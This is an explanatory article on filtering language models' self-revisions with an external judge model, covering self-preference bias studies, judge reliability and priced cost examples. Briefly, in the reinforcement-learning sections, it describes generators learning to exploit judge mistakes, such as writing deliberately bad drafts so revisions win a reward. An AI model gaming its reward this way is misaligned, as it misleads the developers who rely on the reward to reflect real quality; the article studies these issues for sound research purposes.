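# Practical costs of using an external judge model to filter self-revisions

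## How self-revisions are filtered before training

Developers often improve a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of example answers. Having people write those answers is slow and costs money, so many developers have the model write them. The model answers a prompt, critiques its answer, and then rewrites the answer using the critique. The rewrite is called a *self-revision*, and the model that produces it and later trains on it is called the *generator*.

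Some self-revisions improve on the first answer, but others introduce an error or only add words, so the developer *filters* them before training. A judge, usually a language model, reads each revision and returns a *verdict*, and the developer fine-tunes the generator only on revisions with a favourable verdict. The judge can be the generator itself (*self-judging*) or a different model (an *external judge*).

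### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a user writes that the boiler in a rented flat has been broken for two weeks and asks whether to stop paying rent. The generator's first answer is "Yes. Stop paying until the landlord fixes it."

The training software draws a principle from the developer's written list, such as "Warn the user if following the advice could do them serious harm." The generator receives its own answer, the principle and an instruction to find what is wrong. It writes a critique noting that the answer doesn't mention that in many places a landlord can evict a tenant for unpaid rent even when repairs are overdue. Given a further instruction to rewrite the answer, the generator produces "Be careful: in many places you can be evicted for unpaid rent even if the landlord is at fault. Report the fault in writing, keep a copy, and ask a tenants' advice service whether you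 may withhold rent where you live."

The judge now reads the prompt, the principle and both answers, and picks the revision. The software stores the prompt with the revised answer and discards the first answer and the critique. Fine-tuning on many such pairs teaches the generator to give the better answer at the first attempt.

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, and the generator first answers, "Half-fill it with equal parts white vinegar and water, boil it, wait an hour, and rinse it twice." There is little wrong with this answer, but the generator is instructed to find a fault, so it says the answer should stress safety more. Its revision opens with a paragraph on why limescale matters, gives the same four steps, adds that boiling water is hot, and wishes the reader luck. The revision is three times as long and no more useful. A good judge rejects it, and the developer keeps the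 first answer or drops the prompt. But if the judge is biased toward longer answers, it accepts the revision, and the generator is then trained on the padded text.

Overstated critiques are common. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) inspected critiques from a 52-billion-parameter model and found some reasonable but many inaccurate or exaggerated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers.

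*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested a self-revision loop with and without a judge. In the full loop, a model writes feedback on an answer, rewrites it, and compares the new text with the old. This repeats until the judge no longer prefers the new text, or for at most ten rounds. Without the judge, the answers grew wordier, and the fifth rewrite beat the second only 33% of the time, compared with 81% with the judge. Some of that gap follows from the design, because with the judge, an answer reaches a fifth rewrite only if every earlier rewrite was approved.

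Cayir and colleagues also gave the judge the same comparisons ten times, in shuffled order. It always chose the first rewrite over the original answer. Its consistency fell to 80% within four rewrites, and was close to 50%, or chance, between the last accepted answer and the first rejected one. The judge was therefore reliable on large improvements but close to chance on the marginal ones, where the filter decides whether to keep or discard a rewrite.

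Simple rules can do part of the filtering. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a model learns from shortened rewrites of its own reasoning, and each rewrite has to end properly, be shorter than its source, stand on its own and avoid repetition. Of 3,200 rewrites, 2,296 (about 72%) passed. Rules like these would catch the kettle answer, at least if the developer wanted brevity, but they would not check whether the tenant got sound advice.

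### Scores, choices and rubrics

A judge can score each revision, and the developer can keep those above a threshold, but this only works if the scores vary enough. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade answers out of five, adding a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They averaged three gradings because single ones varied. When they left out the training examples that showed the model how to grade, its scores mostly settled at four. Agreement with human raters also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. One model ordered pairs of answers as the raters had 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with another five-point prompt, which asked it to pick one of five described levels.

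In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two texts, so no threshold is needed. For a self-revision, the obvious text to compare against is the first answer. Judges tend to favour a text because it comes first or second, so careful developers swap the order. The larger limitation is that the verdict is only relative, so a revision can beat a terrible first answer and still be poor training data.

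The third form is a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks separately. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall" (a common mistake or omission) and gives each a weight. For the tenant's question, a developer might give five points for the warning about eviction, three for a sensible first step and one for brevity. The first answer would earn one point out of nine and the revision all nine. For the kettle, the padded answer loses points on a criterion for brevity, but it may not be penalized if the judge is only asked which answer is better. Somebody has to write the criteria, though, and often new ones for each prompt. In one experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), each prompt came with four to nine expert-written criteria, about seven on average.

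Tasks with a checkable answer don't need a judge. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the training software compares a solution with the known answer, then has the model rephrase the solution if it is right and start over if it is wrong. Judges are useful for tasks such as advice, explanation and refusals, which no program can check.

### Three uses of a verdict

The judge model's verdicts determine which self-revisions enter the training set, and the judge is not used after that. Sampling many answers and keeping the best is called rejection sampling, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* presents as a simple step developers can take before reinforcement learning.

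The developer can also use the judge's verdict to label a preference pair, which means keeping the rejected text as well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, takes a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the tenant example, the first answer is the rejected one.

Yuan and colleagues tried both fine-tuning on top-graded answers and DPO on preference pairs. Fine-tuning a model on 11,254 extra answers that it had itself graded five out of five brought no gain, as it won 29% of comparisons against the baseline and lost 30%. With DPO on 3,964 pairs, the model won 49.2% and lost 14.5%. This suggests that fine-tuning on filtered answers may not help, but the result may not carry over to self-revisions. The answers were fresh samples, so training mostly reinforced what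 the model already did, whereas a revision can contain something the first attempt lacked. Cayir and colleagues did get a gain from fine-tuning on final revisions alone. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 84.8% on the AlpacaEval benchmark, against 79.3% after training on the unrevised answers. However, those unrevised answers came from a public dataset, not from the model being trained.

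In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict is used as a reward. The generator writes answers during training, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge has to grade answers throughout training, and the generator can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes repeatedly.

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to draft, critique and revise within a single response, and reward it when a judge prefers the revision to the draft. That reward alone would favour a model that wrote bad drafts and then fixed them. To discourage this exploit, they also have the judge compare each draft with the untrained model's answer, and they penalise the model when its draft loses.

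Some developers use the same model first to filter fine-tuning data and then to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes one such pipeline, which trains models to reason over written safety policies. Both steps use a reward model, which is trained to give texts a numerical score for quality. If the judge is external, the provider's contract may treat the two uses differently.

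### From Constitutional AI to trained judges

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, made the critique-and-revision procedure widely known. Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. For each prompt, the model critiqued and revised its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen.

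Bai and colleagues describe no filter on the revisions in Constitutional AI. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites adherence to principles in Constitutional AI as an example of a filtering criterion, but in the original method the principles guide the critiques and revisions, and no step discards bad revisions. Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with separate preference models (reward models trained on human choices), but only to measure them. Harmlessness rose with every round of revision while helpfulness fell, and a filter might have limited this tradeoff.

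Judging began in the second stage, when the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt and a separate "feedback model" chose the less harmful one according to a principle. A preference model was trained on these choices, and its scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, removed the separate judge in January 2024. Their generator wrote four answers to each prompt and graded them itself, and the best and worst formed a DPO pair unless their scores were tied. The procedure had no critique or revision step. They argued that a fixed external judge limits how much the generator can improve, while a generator that also judges can get better at both jobs. Over three versions of the model, its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, and its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo doubled to about 20%. The average length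 of its answers also more than doubled, which they acknowledge may explain some of the wins. Mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses that weakness by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) still closely follows the 2022 recipe, fine-tuning a Mistral model on prompts and revised answers. Rubrics have also spread into reinforcement learning for tasks without checkable answers, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes. Self-judging is still used too. In *SEIF* (2026), a study of instruction following, both the filter and the judge come from the model under training, and their agreement with human annotators changed little over three rounds. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI says on the website of its model Kimi K2 that a language-model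 judge filters simulated tool-use sessions against rubrics, and that the model acts as its own critic in reinforcement learning when answers cannot be checked.

Bell and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge by training an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, once with a strong external judge from OpenAI's GPT family and once with its own untrained version as the judge. On principles absent from training, the model trained with the GPT judge beat the untrained model in 94.7% of comparisons, and the self-judged model did so in 89.2%. A version trained without reinforcement learning won 78.2%. Most of the benefit therefore remained without an external judge. The 5.5-point gap between the first two may not come from the judge's independence, since the GPT judge was also much more capable.

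### Why bring in another model

The case for an external judge rests on *self-preference bias*, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A generator with this bias will accept weak revisions because they read like its own best work. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found the bias in all six models it examined, and found that repeated self-revision made it worse while accurate outside feedback reduced it. However, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) did not detect the bias when models accepted or rejected small corrections that a program had already verified.

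Using an external judge instead of the generator has four drawbacks. Each verdict requires computing time or a payment to the company that runs the judge. Companies that sell access to their models restrict by contract which models customers may train on the output. A judge weaker than the generator may reject good revisions and pass bad ones because they are too difficult for it to assess. A judge biased toward a certain length, tone or layout will keep the revisions that have it, so the generator learns the judge's preferred style along with the better answers.

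## How much bias an external judge removes

A model judging its own revisions makes some mistakes because it wrote the text, and others because the question is hard or because it is biased toward, say, long answers. Using a different model as the judge removes the first kind of mistake but does little about the others, because that model may struggle with the same questions and have the same biases. The benefit therefore depends on how many of the generator's wrong verdicts happen because it wrote the text.

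### Measuring self-preference

To measure the bias, researchers have a model choose between its own answer and another model's on questions where they know which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define it as

> bias = how often the judge prefers its own answer − how often its own answer is really better

Strictly, the first term is the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer, but counting its choices gives the idea.

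Suppose a model judges 100 comparisons between its own answers and a rival's. Its own answer is better in 60 of them, but it picks its own in 72, so the bias is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. This is the net effect of two kinds of mistake. If the model wrongly picks its own answer in 18 of the 40 comparisons where the rival's is better, that adds 0.18 to the bias. If it wrongly picks the rival's answer in 6 of the 60 where its own is better, that subtracts 0.06. A model that made 18 mistakes of each kind would have zero bias, even though it misjudged 36 of the 100 comparisons.

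Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on undeserved wins, which in this example happen 45% of the time (18 out of 40). These mistakes also do more harm in filtering, because they put bad text into the training data, whereas a missed win only wastes good text.

Many published measurements of models' bias toward their own work come from comparisons between different models' answers. When a judge instead compares a revision with the generator's first draft, the generator wrote both, so the bias does not obviously favour either. The published measurements may therefore overstate the problem for developers who only compare revisions with first drafts. The bias is a greater risk when the judge scores a revision by itself or against a rubric.

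Xu and colleagues do provide some evidence from revision loops, though. They found that bias grew over repeated self-revision even as the text became more fluent and easier to understand. The bias was smaller in larger models, and outside feedback reduced it. However, that feedback was part of the revision process, so the experiment did not test an external judge that only decides which revisions to keep. The result also does not extend to inaccurate outside feedback.

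### Mistakes that any judge would make

Most comparisons in which a model's own answer is worse involve questions it finds hard. A model that can't solve a problem may not recognise a correct solution either, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by guessing. In the formula above, those guesses count as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues separated the two with a control. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than that rival's. If the judge picks the other model's bad answer as often as its own, authorship is not the cause. They reran four earlier experiments this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. After the control, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

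Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. It picked other models' wrong answers almost as often, with a difference of 0.3 percentage points. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than other models' inferior summaries.

The control is imperfect because the substitute only has to lose to the same rival, so it could still be better or worse than the answer it replaces. But the results held when Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes with the same wrong answer, or only models of similar ability.

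The average also includes some large biases. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the bias left on MMLU rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 in the 72-billion one. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, the three smallest Qwen models had no remaining bias and the 32-billion one had 11.9 points. The control also removed less of the apparent bias on open-ended tasks. It removed 89% in mathematics and coding but only 68% on a test of truthfulness, where other language models had decided which answer was better. Most of the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so if the trend with size continues, the average for current models may be higher than 10%.

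Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared only answers of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times. Yang and colleagues took the rate at which a model chose its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer when neither was its own. The subtraction is meant to remove preferences unrelated to authorship, such as a liking for length.

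LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest bias. It chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. At the other end of the range, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Some of the 20 models performed close to chance as judges even when one answer was far better. Of the 13 that picked a clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers, and three were roughly neutral.

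Self-judging can also fail in the opposite direction, when a generator undervalues its own work and throws away good revisions. An external judge would then give the developer more training data rather than cleaner data. It is less clear how far to trust the individual figures, since "equal quality" here means that two particular models judged the quality to be equal. In Yang and colleagues' check on deliberately difficult cases, the automatic labels matched the majority view of three human experts 79.8% of the time.

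### Marking against a rubric

Rubric grading, in which the judge marks a single text without comparing it to another, is closer to how many developers filter. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models as both writers and judges. They measured how often a judge passes a text on criteria it fails, then divided the judge's rate for its own texts by its rate for texts by unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and 2 means the judge is twice as likely to overlook failures in its own texts.

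On IFEval, where a program can check instructions such as "no commas", the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47 and were clearly above 1 for only two judges. This fits with Guey and Bougault's results, which did not show the bias in revisions of the same kind. On LiveCodeBench, where the judge decides whether code will pass a given test, eight of the 12 judges were clearly biased, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.

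That ratio sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failing programs. It cannot have passed more than 100% of its own failures, so it wrongly passed at most 5% of other models'. It was the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A strong model's bugs are also likely to be subtler than a weak one's. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard the judges found them, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest. For GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model also from OpenAI, the ratio was 6.0 overall but 1.1 in the hardest group. Difficulty therefore explains part of the bias here too, but much of GPT-5's bias remains unexplained.

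The third test, HealthBench, has human-written criteria for medical conversations, some as subjective as tone. After allowing for how generous it was overall, GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 points too many on a 100-point scale, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 too many. The two Llama models were harder on themselves than on others. No program could supply the right verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family in the study, which probably hides some bias. When they left GPT-5's family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to about 1.67.

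Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both studies, and how it judges its own answers depends on the task. It strongly undervalued its answers to Yang and colleagues' everyday prompts, was close to neutral on HealthBench, with a ratio of 0.93, and had a ratio of 1.78 on code. A developer therefore can't assume that a published finding about whether a model favours itself will hold for a new task. To check, the developer needs a sample of their own prompts with verdicts from people or a program.

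### Judges from the same family

The easiest external judge to adopt is often a sibling of the generator, such as a larger or cheaper model from the same developer. For the three families with only two members in Pombal and colleagues' study, the table compares the LiveCodeBench ratio when each model judges its own code with the ratio when its sibling judges that code.

| Generator | Judged by itself | Judged by its sibling |
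|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 8.95 (GPT-oss-120B) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 11.91 (GPT-5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.70 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.62 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.17 | 1.20 (Llama 4 Maverick) |

Having each Claude model judge the other's code would remove almost none of the favouritism. When GPT-oss-120B judges GPT-5's code, the ratio is less than half of GPT-5's own but still nearly 9, and GPT-5 favours GPT-oss-120B's code more than GPT-oss-120B itself does. Each ratio is relative to how the same judge treats unrelated models, so it doesn't show how many bad programs get through. GPT-5 makes so few mistakes overall that it may still be the better judge of GPT-oss-120B's code.

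Models in a family share a base model, training data or training method, so their writing is similar. If a judge responds to these shared features, it will also respond to them in a sibling's text. Pombal and colleagues found a hint of this when they asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each text. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. A preference for predictable text did not account for the bias, because even among the most predictable programs, judges favoured their own, with a ratio of 1.48.

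A judge from a different developer may still be related to the writer, because developers often train on other companies' model outputs, and nobody has a good measure of how closely two models are related. (The same relationship causes preference leakage if the judge later grades the trained model.) Unrelated judges also make some of the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all 12 writers had failed, so any pass was an error. Judges from five families agreed more than chance would predict about which failures to pass. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, their agreement was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench.

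### Judging a model's own material

Two studies are relevant when one model wrote both texts, as when a judge compares a revision with a first draft. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write pairs of conversations about a document and plant a single flaw in one conversation of each pair. The judge has to identify the worse conversation, the turn that contains the flaw, and which of seven types of flaw it is, such as evasion or self-contradiction. GPT-5.5 wrote the main set of conversations and ranked second of 21 judges on it. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 dropped to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed.

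Tang and colleagues describe this as self-preference, but the judge never chose between its own text and another model's. The result shows that each model did better on material it had written. One possible reason is that a model instructed to write an "evasive" answer has the same idea of evasiveness when it judges. This is not a good argument for self-judging, because the model put these flaws in deliberately, while the flaws in a real self-revision are ones it failed to notice. The change in rank may also mean less than it appears to, because the second set had only 107 usable pairs, and on the main set only 93 rating points separated third place from ninth, with a margin of error of about 50 points on each score.

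Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, found that judges were not consistently more accurate on conversations they had written themselves. They built 1,000 pairs of customer-service conversations, one better than the other, and had 25 models score each conversation separately. A judge was right about a pair if it gave the better conversation the higher score. Three of the judges had also written conversations, so Chang and colleagues compared each one's accuracy on its own pairs with its accuracy on the rest. GPT-oss-120B was 9.1 points more accurate on its own pairs, the smaller GPT-oss-20B was 0.6 points less accurate, and Nvidia's Nemotron Lightning 3.5 was 15.7 points less accurate.

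Chang and colleagues attribute these gaps to difficulty, and the other judges' results mostly support this explanation. Averaged over all 25 judges, accuracy was 74.9% on GPT-oss-120B's pairs and 65.1% on Nemotron's. Nemotron's drop is larger than that average would predict, but Mistral Large 2, a judge of similar overall accuracy, fell by about as much on the same pairs. Three models are too few to rule out a small effect, but the results give a developer little reason to expect a generator to be much better or much worse than other models at ranking pairs of its own texts.

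### Repairing self-judging

If having written the answer causes only some of a generator's judging mistakes, changing how it judges may be cheaper than using an external judge. Yang and colleagues had the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won on most of these criteria. They reasoned that a familiar style can sway one overall impression more easily than the answers to five specific questions.

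They tried this on four models that strongly favoured their own work, and it reduced this bias by an average of 31.5%. Most of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three must have improved by less than 20% on average. Even LongCat's remaining bias was slightly above 0.08, which Yang and colleagues treat as the limit for an objective judge. The judges stayed about as good at spotting clearly better answers. The method needs no retraining, only a longer prompt and more computing per verdict.

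Asking the judge to reason for longer does not reliably reduce its bias. When Yang and colleagues had judges explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias was sometimes slightly higher. Roytburg and colleagues, using their control, found that bias fell in some models but rose in the Qwen family. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was between 1.5 and 1.7 at every setting, with wide margins of error. Claude's rose from about 1.0 at its default setting to about 1.6 with reasoning, but its share of wrong verdicts halved, from 16% to 8%. More reasoning can therefore be worthwhile for the gain in accuracy, even though the remaining mistakes are more biased.

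The format of the verdict matters too. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges picked the better of two models' answers than when they marked one answer against a rubric or gave it a score. This is a possible weakness of Yang and colleagues' repair, which still has the judge choose between two answers, but nobody seems to have compared it directly with judging one answer at a time. On HealthBench, judges were more lenient towards themselves on rubric criteria that describe a fault than on those that describe a merit, and on communication than on following instructions. A developer who wants to keep self-judging could rewrite "is overly verbose" as "answers in under 100 words".

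One compromise is to keep the generator as one of several judges. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five judges from different families, one of which had written the text. On LiveCodeBench, this cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, where there was less bias initially, none of the changes was statistically clear. Removing criteria on which the judges often disagreed also reduced the bias. Both methods require running several models on every text, so they are no cheaper than using a single external judge.

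### From verdicts to a trained model

All of these studies measure judging, and none compares a generator trained on revisions it selected itself with a copy trained on revisions an external judge selected. Xu and colleagues followed the bias through rounds of revision but report no training on the revisions. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, but as a judge. The closest to a direct test is Bell and colleagues' comparison, which slightly favoured the external judge. However, they used the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning rather than as a filter, and the external judge was also the more capable model.

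The example of 100 comparisons gives a rough idea of what a filter might gain. The self-judging model kept 72 of its answers, of which 18 (25%) were bad. If 10.4% of those undeserved wins came from authorship, the average Roytburg and colleagues found, an unrelated judge of the same ability would keep about 16 bad answers, or 23% of all it kept. In one of their most biased cases, Google's Gemma 2 9B on AlpacaEval, about half of the undeserved wins were still attributed to authorship after the control. At that rate, the new judge would keep about 9 bad answers, or 14%.

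Those figures assume that the new judge recognises good answers as well as the generator does and differs only in not having written them. If it is also more accurate, the data will improve further, but a more accurate version of the generator would bring much of the same improvement. Nobody has measured how a fall from 25% to 23%, or to 14%, affects the trained model. Pombal and colleagues expect the bias to do more harm in reinforcement learning, by helping the generator exploit its judge sooner, but they have not tested this.

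## What it costs to run an external judge

Companies that host language models usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They set one price for the input tokens a model reads and a higher one for the output tokens it writes. The bill for filtering is therefore

> cost = revisions × calls per revision × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

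with both token counts taken per call. Dividing the bill by the number of revisions kept gives the cost per training example. A strict filter costs as much to run as a lenient one, but each example that survives it costs more.

### A priced example

Suppose a developer has 100,000 self-revisions and uses a judge to compare each one with the generator's first answer. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 200,000 calls. Each call uses 2,000 input tokens (instructions, criteria, the user's prompt and the two answers) and 400 output tokens (a short explanation and a verdict). The total is 400 million input tokens and 80 million output tokens. The developer keeps 40% of the revisions, or 40,000.

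OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the job's 400 million input tokens cost $3,200. Its 80 million output tokens, a sixth of the total, cost the same amount, which brings the bill to $6,400, or 16 cents per revision kept.

The table repeats the calculation for other judges at December 2026 list prices. These come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, and, for the small GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI.

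| Judge | Input / output price per million tokens | Whole job | Per revision kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $6,400 | 16 cents |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $3,200 | 8 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $800 | 2 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $320 | 0.8 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $80 | 0.2 cents |
| Small open-weight model on a busy rented GPU | about $0.24 for either | about $114 | 0.3 cents |

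A frontier judge can cost less in practice than the example suggests. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, paid about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 Astra, or roughly $2,400 for 200,000 calls at that rate. That model costs more per token than its successor, but they ran it at low reasoning effort and had it return only a verdict and probabilities, with no explanation.

### Running the judge on one's own hardware

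The last row of the table is the least certain. A developer who runs an open-weight model pays for graphics processors (GPUs) by the hour, so the price per token depends on how many tokens the GPUs process each hour.

The model's size determines how many GPUs it needs. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) allows two bytes of memory per parameter, so a 27-billion-parameter judge needs 54 gigabytes and fits on one large data-centre GPU. The biggest open-weight models need far more. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts Kimi K2 on 16 A100 GPUs, which cost $240,000 to buy, and estimates their capacity at 507 million tokens a month, almost all of which the example would use.

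Published costs per token vary widely. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) estimates $0.238 per million tokens for a Llama model if the GPU is always fully loaded, but says the cost is much higher when requests arrive slowly. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) got only about 288 million tokens a month from one A100 rented at $3.07 an hour, or nearly $8 per million tokens. At that rate, the example would cost about $3,700 instead of $114. Much of the gap is probably due to how many requests the GPU handled at once. Filtering should cost closer to the lower figure, because the developer has all 200,000 requests ready at the start and can return the GPU when the job is done.

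Renting an Nvidia H100 costs about $2 to $12 an hour, with one market median near $3.39, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*. Buying a consumer card can be much cheaper if it is used heavily. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts electricity and hardware together at no more than a few cents per million tokens for short prompts, which would bring the example to between $5 and $26. That figure spreads the price of the card over two years of heavy use. At a million tokens a day, the card would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself.

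The better reasons to self-host a small judge are control over the model version and the data. Saving money is a weak reason, since GPT-6 Luna would do the job for $80.

### What multiplies the bill

The example already doubles the number of calls so that the judge sees each pair in both orders. In Li and colleagues' tests, JEV, a small commercial judge, changed its verdict in 95 of 1,850 pairs when they reversed the order, and GPT-6 was steadier. The second call therefore changes nothing in about 19 cases out of 20. But it matters more in filtering than those figures suggest, because many revisions differ only slightly from the first answer, and judges are least consistent on those.

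Cost rises in proportion to the number of votes, so three votes in each order would bring the bill for the frontier judge to $19,200. Judging several candidates per prompt also multiplies the cost, and more steeply if the judge compares them with one another. Four revisions of one answer form six pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 12 calls instead of the original two.

Rubrics lengthen the input, and some developers also send each criterion as a separate request so that the verdict on one doesn't affect the next. With seven criteria, the example would then need 1.4 million requests. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that the cost rises by a much smaller factor than the number of requests.

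Reasoning can cost more than any of these. Providers bill reasoning tokens as output, even if the developer only wants the verdict. If GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning per call, the example would cost another $16,000, for a total of $22,400. A higher effort setting can use more tokens, though OpenAI notes that the price per token stays the same. Reasoning may still be worth the cost. In Pombal and colleagues' test, it halved the share of wrong verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

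Claude models since Opus 4.7 split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones, according to eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*. A token budget based on an older Claude model would be too low by about that much.

### Compared with self-judging, people and training

Self-judging also uses tokens, so an external judge adds only the difference between the two bills. If the generator is a small model that could judge its own revisions for $114 on a rented GPU, using GPT-6.2 Astra instead costs $6,286 more, and using GPT-6 Luna costs $34 less. A developer whose generator is larger than the judge may save more.

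In the earlier example of 100 comparisons, an unrelated judge of equal ability kept about two fewer bad answers than the self-judging model. If that rate held here, the extra $6,286 would exclude about 2,000 bad revisions from the training data, at roughly $3 each. A frontier judge should exclude more when the generator is small, but the developer would then be paying for the judge's ability as well as its independence.

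Human annotation costs far more than any of these judges. Yang and colleagues spent $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that people would have charged $5,000 to $7,500, or $2.50 to $3.75 per answer. At those rates, 100,000 revisions would cost $250,000 to $375,000, about 40 to 60 times as much as using a frontier model. Specialists such as doctors would presumably charge more. A developer still needs some human labels to check the judge, and these can cost more than the judge itself. 500 labels would cost at least $1,250, more than judging all 100,000 revisions with Claude Haiku 4.5.

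Fine-tuning can be cheaper than judging. Together AI charges for every token in the dataset on each pass, plus any tokens used for validation, according to its *Fine-Tuning Pricing*. CostBench's *Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026* lists a starting price of $0.48 per million tokens for LoRA on models of up to 16 billion parameters. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. If each of the 40,000 kept examples is 800 tokens long and the developer makes three passes, training processes 96 million tokens and costs about $46. Even judging with GPT-6 Luna costs more, at $80. The main reason is that the judge reads all 100,000 revisions twice, each time with a first answer and a set of instructions, while training uses only the revisions that pass. Larger generators and full fine-tuning cost more, so the comparison will not hold for every project.

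### Savings that leave the verdicts alone

A developer can reduce the cost by using simple programmed rules to filter out some revisions before calling the judge. If the rules removed 28% of the revisions, as in the earlier study of shortened reasoning, the bill for the frontier judge in the example would fall to about $4,600.

The second order is also often unnecessary. If a revision has to win in both orders, one that loses the first comparison has already failed. When half of the revisions lose their first comparison, skipping the second call for those cuts the bill by a quarter without changing which revisions pass.

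Batch processing saves more. The developer submits requests together and accepts a delay, so the provider can run them when it has spare capacity. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge half price for input and output. Anthropic's batches can take up to 24 hours and hold at most 100,000 requests or 256 megabytes, according to eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026*. At about four characters per token, the example's requests come to 1.6 gigabytes, so the developer would have to split them into at least seven batches.

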